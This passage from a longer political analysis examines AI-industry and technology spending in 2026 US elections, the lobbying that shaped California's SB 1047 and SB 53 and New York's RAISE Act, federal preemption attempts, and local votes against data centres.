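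Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, is the most striking case. In April the labour leader Ada Briceño expected to finish in the top two in the June primary. She had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and her campaign's own polling put her solidly ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Cerritos city council member Mark Pulido. Between 9 April and 2 June, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two gambling businesses known as cardrooms spent $500,000 to support Briceño, so outside money favoured Pulido by about 18 to one.

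Pulido advanced to the November election and won the seat. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had survived the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me." A losing candidate has a motive for saying so, and a campaign's internal polls tend to flatter the candidate. Still, the evidence of an effect is stronger here than in any of the congressional races, because there was polling before the advertising, nearly all the advertising was on one side, and the race ended the opposite way from the early polling.

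The $9.2 million spent on the race was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, for a seat in an 80-member chamber. State races can be cheap, but they become expensive when several rich donors target the same one.

Technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million on Scott Sakakihara, a Union City council member running in Silicon Valley's Senate District 10, according to *Silicon Valley PACs’ $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*, San Jose Inside's longer version of Wolffe's article. The figure comes from a website that campaigns against technology money in politics. Sakakihara eliminated the consumer advocate Anne Kepner and the San Jose council member David Cohen in the primary and won in November.

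Wolffe's article reports that almost all of the candidates whom the new committees favoured won. Five months earlier, a KQED discussion of the June primaries had concluded that candidates backed by technology money mostly lost, with some notable exceptions. The two may be talking about different races, because the June discussion covered contests "up and down the ballot" and not only the legislature. The timing also matters, because candidates who lost in June were not on the November ballot, so a count made after the general election tends to include those who won their primaries and leave out those who lost.

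California Leads also backed Republicans in November, and several of them lost, including incumbents Senator Tony Strickland and Assembly member Greg Wallis. A strategist for the committee declined to comment on the losses, which look like a smaller version of the South Carolina result.

The clearest defeat among Democrats came in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a Marin County supervisor. Jackie Elward, a Rohnert Park city council member backed by labour unions, made the billionaires' money a main theme of the campaign and won.

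In both Assembly races, business donors spent millions on a moderate Democrat against a progressive supported by organized labour. Of the two progressives, Briceño lost in the June primary, when few people vote, and Elward won in November, when many more do. This fits the idea that money has more effect when turnout is low. But turnout is only one possible reason for the difference, because the donors also spent more than twice as much in Briceño's race in District 67, and Elward had months to tell voters where the other side's money came from.

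### What the California donors wanted

Not all nine wins should count as victories for AI companies. Grow California and California Leads both say they want to be a counterweight to labour unions, according to Wolffe's *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test* (2026), and unions spent millions in response. Airbnb, one of the main funders of the campaign against Briceño, has plenty of business before the state that is unrelated to AI.

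Taxes were another concern. In *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026), Larsen says the committee began before anyone proposed a state wealth tax, but he calls the proposal "a gift" because it stirred other rich people to act. By then, a separate group that includes Google co-founder Sergey Brin had collected $35 million and donated millions to a housing bond and an initiative to speed up building permits.

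AI was nevertheless among the reasons. Johnson and Kimelman report that technology companies were resisting a growing volume of state regulation, and that Meta spent record sums on lobbying in 2025 as the industry tried to soften AI rules. A legislator who owes a seat to a coalition of business donors will probably hear from all of them. But a moderate Democrat who is sceptical of unions may still support an AI safety bill, and the election results alone do not show which of the nine would.

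### Meta in Texas, and its refund

Meta took the same approach in Texas with less money. Its Republican committee, Forge the Future Project, spent more than $1.2 million on candidates before the March primary, according to Waltens in the news site Texas Scorecard. About $495,000, or nearly 40%, went to support Kelly Hancock, a candidate for state comptroller, the official who manages the state's finances. Three state Senate candidates received between $152,000 and $194,000 each.

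The rest went to eight members of the Texas House who were seeking re-election. None received more than $38,000, and together they received a little over $200,000. Sitting legislators usually win their primaries, so a few mailings paid for by Meta are unlikely to have changed any of these results. The payments make more sense as a way of earning goodwill before the legislature meets in 2027. The leaders of both chambers have made data centres one of their priorities, and if Meta gained anything, it will appear in committee work.

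Meta received refunds of $25 million from the $65 million it had committed to two political groups. It had committed $45 million to a national committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a California group. In July and August, the national committee returned $22 million and the California group returned $3 million, according to a *New York Times* article cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Greg Brockman also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

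The refund is some evidence against the view that state elections are a bargain, because a company that found a bargain would normally spend more. Meta may have concluded that its name did more harm than its money did good. Or the bargain may have been real and Meta ran out of good candidates, since a state House incumbent who costs $38,000 to support does not need $500,000. Both explanations are consistent with Meta taking its money back after most of the primaries were over.

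### What the advertisements said

Most people who saw the AI groups' advertisements would not have known that AI was the reason for them. In Texas, most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI. American Mission presented Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior," and mentioned technology only to say that Gober supported investing in it to defeat China. Its advertisement for Steinmann promised to advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable.

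In Illinois, television advertisements and fliers for Democrats promised to stand up to Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to the industries that paid for them. Adam Green, who co-founded a committee that works to elect anti-corporate progressives, complained to Brown that corporations were paying to present the candidates they backed as "fearless progressives." The committees' names didn't reveal their positions on AI either. "Defending Our Values" and "Jobs and Democracy," for example, both support stricter AI rules.

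The two camps had different reasons for leaving AI out. Leading the Future's position is unpopular. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Public First could have benefited from that concern, but AI was a low priority for voters. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. A committee that wants to win is therefore better off talking about the cost of living.

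By the autumn, Democratic campaigns had instead chosen to criticise technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements that did so, at a cost of about $60 million by some estimates, and found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. One 2026 advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, the Republican candidate in North Carolina's 1st district, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep up the attack, and its count includes advertisements about Elon Musk, tax breaks and electricity costs as well as AI. Even so, the groups that AI companies paid to advertise were usually not the ones raising AI in 2026.

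### Why money won in some places and lost in others

The table compares six of the races. It leaves out what the candidates' own campaigns spent.

| Race | Outside money for one side | What it was up against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, US House primary | $15–19 million for Bores | $8 million from Leading the Future; $10 million from Michael Bloomberg for Lasher | Bores lost |
| Illinois, US House primary for Kelly's seat | over $1 million for Jackson | about $1 million from a Public First committee | Jackson lost |
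| Texas, US House primary | $747,000 for Gober | no rival AI committee | Gober won |
| South Carolina, US Senate, November | $4.8 million for Graham | a national swing to Democrats | Graham lost |
| California Assembly 67, primary | $9.2 million for Pulido or against Briceño | $500,000 from two cardrooms | Pulido advanced, and won in November |
| California Assembly 12, November | nearly $4 million for Elward's opponent | a union-backed campaign about the money itself | Elward won |

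Low salience is the explanation closest to the theory of low-turnout venues. Advertisements should have more influence in little-known statehouse races, where reporters are also less likely to ask who paid for them. The District 67 and District 12 results fit this account, since AI money failed in the race where it had become the main news story. But a race for Congress can also go largely unnoticed, as Gober's did outside Texas, and a state race can draw wide attention. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary in June after months of publicity about his AI transparency bill, which the White House had pressed him to drop, and he used the campaign to attack AI money. Public attention seems to have mattered more than whether the seat was in Congress or a state legislature.

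Political analysts gave KQED a simpler reason for the California wins: the technology committees mostly supported Democrats in safe Democratic districts. The national swing toward Democrats explains the AI groups' November losses in close congressional races and California Leads' losses among Republicans, so part of the contrast between Congress and the statehouse is a difference between the parties. Safe seats cannot explain the primaries, though, because the better-funded AI camp lost in Manhattan's 12th district, which is as safe as any in California.

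The primaries fit better with the idea that outside spending wins races when the other side doesn't match it. Gober and Pulido had large advantages in outside spending, while Bores and Jackson faced opponents with comparable sums behind them. This would also explain why a race in which AI groups spent over $20 million produced so little for either camp, since much of their spending cancelled out. But this evidence is weaker because donors choose where to spend. They may have avoided races in which a rival was likely to respond, and the races they chose may have been easier to win for other reasons, such as a weak opponent.

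Some of the winners, including Sell in Texas and the eight Texas House members whom Meta supported, would have won without help. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that in most cases AI committees support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Several of the nine Californians would perhaps have won without help too, but Pulido would not have, if Briceño's polling was close to right. Among the races won by candidates the money supported, only District 67 has evidence that the candidate was losing before the money arrived, and that evidence comes from the losing campaign.

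## How organized groups influence AI bills in state legislatures

Legislators settle the wording of laws after elections, when few voters are watching. A group that spent nothing on campaigns can still supply a bill's text, technical advice and supporting witnesses. Its influence depends on how much legislators need this help and how much they fear a reaction from voters.

### Legislators who need help

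Many state legislators have another job and few staff. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) quotes Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative whose staff was his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was not sitting. A Virginia legislator complained in 1981 that nobody could read more than 1,600 bills in five weeks.

The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that effective lobbyists mostly give legislators who already agree with them the research, talking points and polling that those legislators have no time to gather, and seldom buy votes or convert opponents. Bills that come with this help take less effort to pass, so more of them pass.

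Hertel-Fernandez tested a version of this idea on the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills together. Legislators can then introduce these bills in their own states with few changes. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. ALEC gives no money to campaigns, so its record is a fair guide to what drafting and research can achieve without election spending, although its corporate members may donate separately.

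An internal ALEC document from 1995 listed 231 state laws based on its model bills. Hertel-Fernandez compared the list with a 1995 survey of state legislators in 49 states. A further analysis covered 1,236 individual legislators in ten states and used committee leadership posts as a sign of access to expert staff. The table shows the statistical models' predictions at the extremes.

| Measure | Higher prediction | Lower prediction |
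|---|---|---|
| Laws based on ALEC bills, per state | 14, where legislators spent least time on policy | about 2, where they spent most |
| Laws based on ALEC bills, per state | 8, under the most conservative government | 3, under the most liberal |
| ALEC's share of a legislator's bills | 17%, with no committee leadership posts | 7%, with three or more |
| ALEC's share of a very conservative legislator's bills | 35%, with no leadership posts | 10%, with three or more |

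Most states were far from the extremes, and the median state enacted three ALEC bills. Lack of staff and time mattered much less in liberal states. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was 11 laws in the most conservative state. In the most liberal state it was three, which Hertel-Fernandez could not distinguish from zero. Free bill drafting therefore seems to help sympathetic legislators do more, with little sign that it changes minds.

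The study covers only one year, and it cannot show that the same legislators would have passed different laws with more staff. ALEC also had a reason to make its list long, although the document was for internal use and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the bills in ten states to real legislation. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, compares nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013 and estimates that legislators derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws from them. That is about 83 laws a year, far below ALEC's count for 1995. Either ALEC counted generously or the leaked proposals were incomplete.

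Any group with a clear aim and good drafters could do what ALEC does. In 1995 the left had no organisation of similar size, so legislatures' shortage of staff mostly helped business. AI safety non-profits also write bills, supply experts and find legislators willing to introduce the bills.

The two states with the best-known AI safety laws, California and New York, have full-time legislators and large staffs, so outside drafting should matter less there. California legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills in 1995, more than in any state except Illinois, but California enacted very few of them. Another political scientist, Lynda Powell, expects interest groups to have more influence in professional legislatures, because seats there are worth more and cost more to win. The technology industry's spending on California's 2026 races fits her argument. The two views are compatible if outside drafts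 matter most in less professional legislatures and donations matter most in professional ones.

### Voters who rarely notice

Rogers finds in *Accountability in State Legislatures* that legislators who rely on outside groups have little reason to worry about offending voters. In a 2023 Niskanen Center interview, *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, Rogers reports that only 11% of voters could recall their state representative's name, and 75% could not name anything the representative had done. Between 2001 and 2020, about 35% of state legislators who sought re-election had no opponent in either the primary or the general election, and only about 2% lost a primary. Legislators seem to know how little voters see. In a survey that Rogers cites, 15% of legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies they disliked.

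Yet state policy does follow public opinion over time. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017), which covers the states from 1936 to 2014, found that when a state's residents became more liberal, its policies later did too. The change was slow and came largely from politicians who adapted while in office. According to MIT News, the link was stronger outside the South. In the Niskanen Center interview, Warshaw gives the example of Virginia, where Republicans accepted an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, after Democrats gained seats but not a majority in 2017.

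Rogers accepts these findings but thinks they show too little democracy. State policy matches majority opinion about 59% of the time, and the figure has been rising by about three points a decade. Rogers compares legislators to drivers who slow down where they expect a speed trap, and worries that legislators are learning how few traps there are. Warshaw replies that legislators with extreme voting records lose one to three percentage points at a general election, which is not far below the penalty in Congress, and that politicians may respond to a modest threat.

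Part of the disagreement may come from the subjects studied. Residents have opinions about Medicaid, and pollsters ask about it, but few people have an opinion on whether an AI law should cover companies with revenue above $100 million or $500 million.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He argues that when voters pay little attention to an issue, business usually gets the rules it wants, because politicians gain nothing from mastering the details and depend on companies' expertise. When voters start to care, politicians can win support by opposing business, and its advantage shrinks. This suggests that public opinion should have some effect on whether a state regulates AI, while organized groups should have more effect on what the law requires.

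### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models. Three non-profits sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, adopt safety plans, build in a way to shut them down and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

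The sponsors of California's SB 1047 gave legislators access to leading AI researchers, which most of them lacked. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, endorsed the bill. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also gave members their own analysis, in which they called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists technology companies and labour organisations among the supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents.

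Companies tried both to change the bill and to stop it. In August Wiener accepted amendments that Anthropic and others had sought, which dropped a proposed state agency and a criminal penalty for false safety statements and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to the news site techyes. The trade associations remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and beyond repair, and asked for a national approach instead. OpenAI also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws.

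The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), but Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the most advanced models might give the public "a false sense of security" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still act on them (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

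The veto does not fit easily with a simple version of Culpepper's argument. SB 1047 attracted international attention, and Wiener's office cited polls showing overwhelming support, yet its industry opponents got the result they wanted. Perhaps the attention came mainly from people who follow AI, and Newsom expected few voters to remember the veto. A governor may also worry about jobs and investment even when the public is watching. The sponsors blamed the industry's wealth, while Newsom cited policy reasons, and the public record does not establish which mattered more. Three non-profits got a demanding bill through the legislature of the most populous state, but they still had to persuade the governor.

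### SB 53 and the price of a signature

After SB 1047 was defeated, Newsom asked a group of researchers for recommendations, and Wiener used their June 2025 report to revise a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. The bill relied on disclosure and set no safety standards for models. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents to the state.

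Opponents obtained further changes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 13 ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns." The table shows some of them.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | required from 2030 | not required |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
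| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | included contractors | excludes contractors |
| Updating who the law covers | Attorney General could issue rules | a state department makes recommendations |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside a company | public disclosure | confidential summaries to the state |

For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The largest AI companies would hardly notice it. They would probably care more about bad publicity and the possibility that a published plan could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

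Legislators made these changes late, amending the bill on 5 September 2025. The committee considered it on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 the next day. Committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) even reprinted a supporters' letter praising the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered, although the amendments had removed that power. Senate staff listed 48 supporters and eight opponents, so the side with far fewer names had a large effect on the final text. But the opponents included trade associations that represent many companies, and the list doesn't show how hard anyone lobbied.

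AI companies were divided over SB 53. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that the company had worked with Wiener to "bring industry to the table." Large companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. After Newsom signed it on 29 September, Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI welcomed what it saw as a path to harmonization with federal rules, since developers can meet the law's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that a state office has designated.

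SB 53 was not a case of capture, since it gave the companies new legal duties and several trade groups opposed it to the end. Polls also gave legislators little reason to think that the public wanted no regulation. Some of the difference from SB 1047 reflects the researchers' advice as well as lobbying. Still, the September amendments overwhelmingly weakened the bill. In their letter, the sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. That argument was a good way to win votes, but it limits how much credit the sponsors can claim for changing company behaviour. Their main achievement was to make voluntary promises enforceable and protect some employees who report a breach.

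One amendment barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models. This gave companies a single set of rules within the state, and many of them wanted Congress to set national rules that states could not exceed.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores wrote it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes led it in the Senate; both are Democrats from New York City. Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it, while technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The bill required the largest AI developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

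The companies' best opportunity to influence the bill came after the vote. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the next session, and the two sides can bargain for months. Most of this bargaining is private, with no committee hearing or recorded vote until the terms are settled. At this stage, lobbyists need to persuade the governor's office, which can threaten a veto, instead of a majority in both chambers. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing much of the text with language from SB 53, and signed the bill in December after reaching a compromise.

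The compromise removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The bill's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's usual 15 days, and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

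Companies weakened the strongest provisions of New York's law, but Encode and its partners also influenced it, because Hochul borrowed from California text they had helped write. ALEC's model bills spread between states in much the same way, although ALEC had to promote them, while Hochul had her own reasons to choose a law that the industry already had to follow.

### A Utah bill and a short session

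Utah's legislature usually meets for only 45 days a year. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for protecting the public and children, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

The ALEC research suggests that a ready-made bill should do well in such a legislature, especially with an author from the majority party. But the White House told Utah lawmakers that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law. Few outside groups have as much influence over Republican legislators as a Republican president, so the case is weak evidence of what an AI company could have achieved alone.

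Busy legislators are not always easy to influence. In a 45-day session, the shortage of time that leads them to accept a prepared draft can also prevent them from passing it. A sponsor has to get a bill through committees, two chambers and the governor's office before the session ends, while an opponent needs only to delay it at one of those points. Warshaw found a strong bias towards existing policy for similar reasons. Outside groups may therefore have more leverage when they want to stop an AI bill than when they want to pass one.

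### Why a large state attracts rivals

A law in one large state can change what companies do everywhere. Car makers sold cleaner cars in other states partly because California, with its huge market, required them. The case is stronger for AI safety plans because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. The plan it publishes under California's SB 53 for managing that model's risks therefore gives people in other states much of the same information.

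California's legislature is attractive to safety groups because its laws can reach nearly all the leading American developers. Three non-profits that could not get a bill through Congress obtained disclosures from those developers by working in Sacramento. The reach of California's laws also gives companies a reason to fight bills there with the resources they would use in Washington. KQED describes SB 1047 as Silicon Valley lobbyists' top target in 2024, and opponents enlisted national politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. A similar bill in a small state might face less resistance, but companies could more easily threaten to withhold a product there than to leave California.

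State AI bills also compete with one another for attention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), SB 1047 was one of roughly 50 AI-related bills before California legislators that year. Few reporters could follow them all, so a company might lose a publicized fight over catastrophic risk but win concessions on a little-read bill about workplace software.

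### How Congress could take the issue away

Many companies began asking Congress to preempt state laws before the first state safety law passed. Wiener said in 2024 that he would welcome a strong federal law replacing SB 1047, but he expected Congress to struggle to pass one. Lima-Strong reports that when Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said the federal government should take the lead and objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI. The dispute is therefore more about whether Congress should block state rules before it has strict ones of its own than about whether it should write rules.

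In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a long budget bill that passed by one vote. At least one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. Low attention helps organized groups in Congress as well as in statehouses. Once the provision became widely known, state attorneys general of both parties, Republican governors and child safety groups opposed it, as did musicians who wanted to keep state protections against AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The episode fits Culpepper's argument unusually well, since the provision survived only until many people noticed it.

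Supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. It called for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state rules except in certain areas, including child safety and most state powers over data-centre infrastructure. Residents who oppose data centres therefore had less to lose from this plan than groups whose main achievements were laws on AI models.

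An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor an agency can do so, and has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, but the administration has to win the case first. By late October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* was describing a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. Even before a judgment, a lawsuit can lead a state to delay enforcement or a legislature to decide against a similar bill.

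Congress came closer to a bargain in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of federal proposals. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development, the kind of regulation McCune had objected to in SB 53. In return, leading companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced audits twice a year. Opponents had removed independent audits, among other requirements, from SB 53. State laws may therefore have given safety advocates something to bargain with in Washington, even though the draft would have suspended many of those laws.

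House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of stricter rules had to weigh a proposed federal audit requirement against state laws that were already in force or soon would be.

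Congress had not broadly preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. President Trump can veto any standard Democrats write, and Democrats can block a moratorium that offers little in return. Until they agree, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valuable as rules and as bargaining positions, and companies still have reason to fight the next state bill.

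## How opposition reduces the advantage

A group that wins while few people are watching can lose its advantage once more people start to watch. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the best-known account of this in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), which compares a political conflict to a street fight with a crowd around it. The crowd is much stronger than either fighter, so even when the two are badly matched, the result depends on which onlookers join in. The winning fighter wants the crowd to stay out, while the losing fighter has good reason to call for help.

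Schattschneider argues that losers have a motive to draw onlookers into a conflict, but they may not succeed. Onlookers may not care, and some may help the winner.

According to Berry and Gersen, a school board that strays too far from what residents want can bring non-voters to the polls. This limit does not depend on a losing group. Officials who expect non-voters to turn out will hold back, so the threat can work without any rise in turnout.

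Together the two arguments suggest a sequence in which a group gets what it wants in a venue few people watch, someone notices the decision or the money behind it, and opponents organize and bring in people who had ignored the venue, so the next decision there has a much larger audience. Data centres are a good test of this sequence because the organized side is often the residents. Developers tend to win first, before a town council or a utility regulator, which gives residents a reason to widen the dispute.

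### From a council meeting to a ballot

*Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the mayors of Fargo, North Dakota, and Harwood, a nearby town of about 940 people, signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer Applied Digital. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Harwood council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry that September. The software developer who led the opposition told Rogelberg that residents heard of the project only about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and forums well beyond what the law requires.

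Opponents formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and by January they had drafted a town charter amendment to require an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved a large industrial project. Harwood rejected it by 325 votes to 105 on 3 November 2026. Turnout was not low, since the 430 ballots equaled 46% of the town's population, including children.

The residents had widened the conflict and lost by 51 points. The amendment would not have affected the data centre already under construction, so people who disliked that project had less reason to vote for it. The amendment also covered other large developments, and Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed it, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

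### Forty of 41 measures

Voters that day sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with Harwood the only exception, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Redbud Consulting, whose figures Rogelberg uses, counts 45 measures, also with Harwood as the only exception. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states. The totals probably differ because people disagree about which measures concern data centres.

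Ohio held 21 of the votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. The volunteer movement Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. One of its founders told Ruddock that at least five of the state's measures won around 70% of the vote or more.

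The 41 places were probably more hostile to data centres than average, because residents have to organize before most such questions reach a ballot. The results therefore do not show that 98% of American towns would vote against one. A super PAC's win rate has the same problem, but for data centres, polls provide a check. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters nationally said they would oppose one in their own community. The organized residents wanted what most people around them also wanted, and they did not need low turnout to get it.

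In Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Piqua also approved a ban. Berry and Gersen expect officials to fear this kind of punishment, and some officials elsewhere had tried to avoid it. Stanciuc reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits for data centres. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium and blamed him for the speed of building. In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey stopped taking applications for a data-centre tax exemption in June, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*.

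Maine shows how the losing side in a policy fight can try another venue. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a state moratorium on data centres, and the government-relations firm MultiState says communities across the country turned to ballot measures after the veto. The veto may have had little to do with those measures, since residents of other states had their own reasons to pursue them. But the moratorium's supporters in Maine soon had another chance, because the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause on data centre construction.

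### Votes at low turnout

If data-centre opponents won mainly because a small number of angry people turned out, they should do much better in quiet elections than in November. The earlier local votes give little sign of this, because opponents won those too. On 7 April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of roughly 12,000, held what was apparently the first anti-data-centre referendum in any American municipality (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). Residents objected to a campus planned by Vantage Data Centers with President Trump's support, and they approved a rule requiring voter consent for tax incentives. Krawczyk (2026), in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, presents the rule as a new hurdle for developers. By 11 August, according to Ballotpedia, voters across the country had decided four data-centre measures,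 all in favour of tighter limits.

Four votes are too few to show whether opponents' margins shrink as turnout rises. Georgia is a better comparison because its voters faced much the same question twice in twelve months.

Georgians elect the five members of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates the utility Georgia Power's rates and profits and approves its plans for new power plants. Its decisions affect how much of the cost of supplying data centres falls on households. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How two obscure races became a referendum on Georgia Power bills* (2025) reports that the state had not held a general election for the commission in five years, partly because of a lawsuit over how voters choose its members. During that time, an all-Republican commission approved six rate increases in about three years. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up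 power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the increases added $43 a month to the average household's bill.

Only about 189,000 people, under 3% of registered voters, voted in the June 2025 statewide primaries for two seats on Georgia's utility commission. Climate Power's *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility boards* describes organizers visiting an apartment complex in Milledgeville, where one resident had never heard of the commission. Climate Power took part in that campaign and has an interest in its success.

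Both Democrats won in November 2025. A year later, one of them, Peter Hubbard, faced the same Republican, Fitz Johnson, in a much larger election. The table's 2025 results come from the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025). The spending figures are minimums and come from Swartz and from Amy's *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out* (2025).

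| Race | Votes for the two candidates | Democrat's margin | Outside spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 2, November 2025 | 1.56 million | 25.5 points | over $3 million from environmental groups, both 2025 races |
| District 3, November 2025 (Hubbard v. Johnson) | 1.56 million | 25.9 points | included above |
| District 3, November 2026 (Hubbard v. Johnson) | 4.15 million | 12.8 points | over $5 million from all outside groups, both 2026 races |
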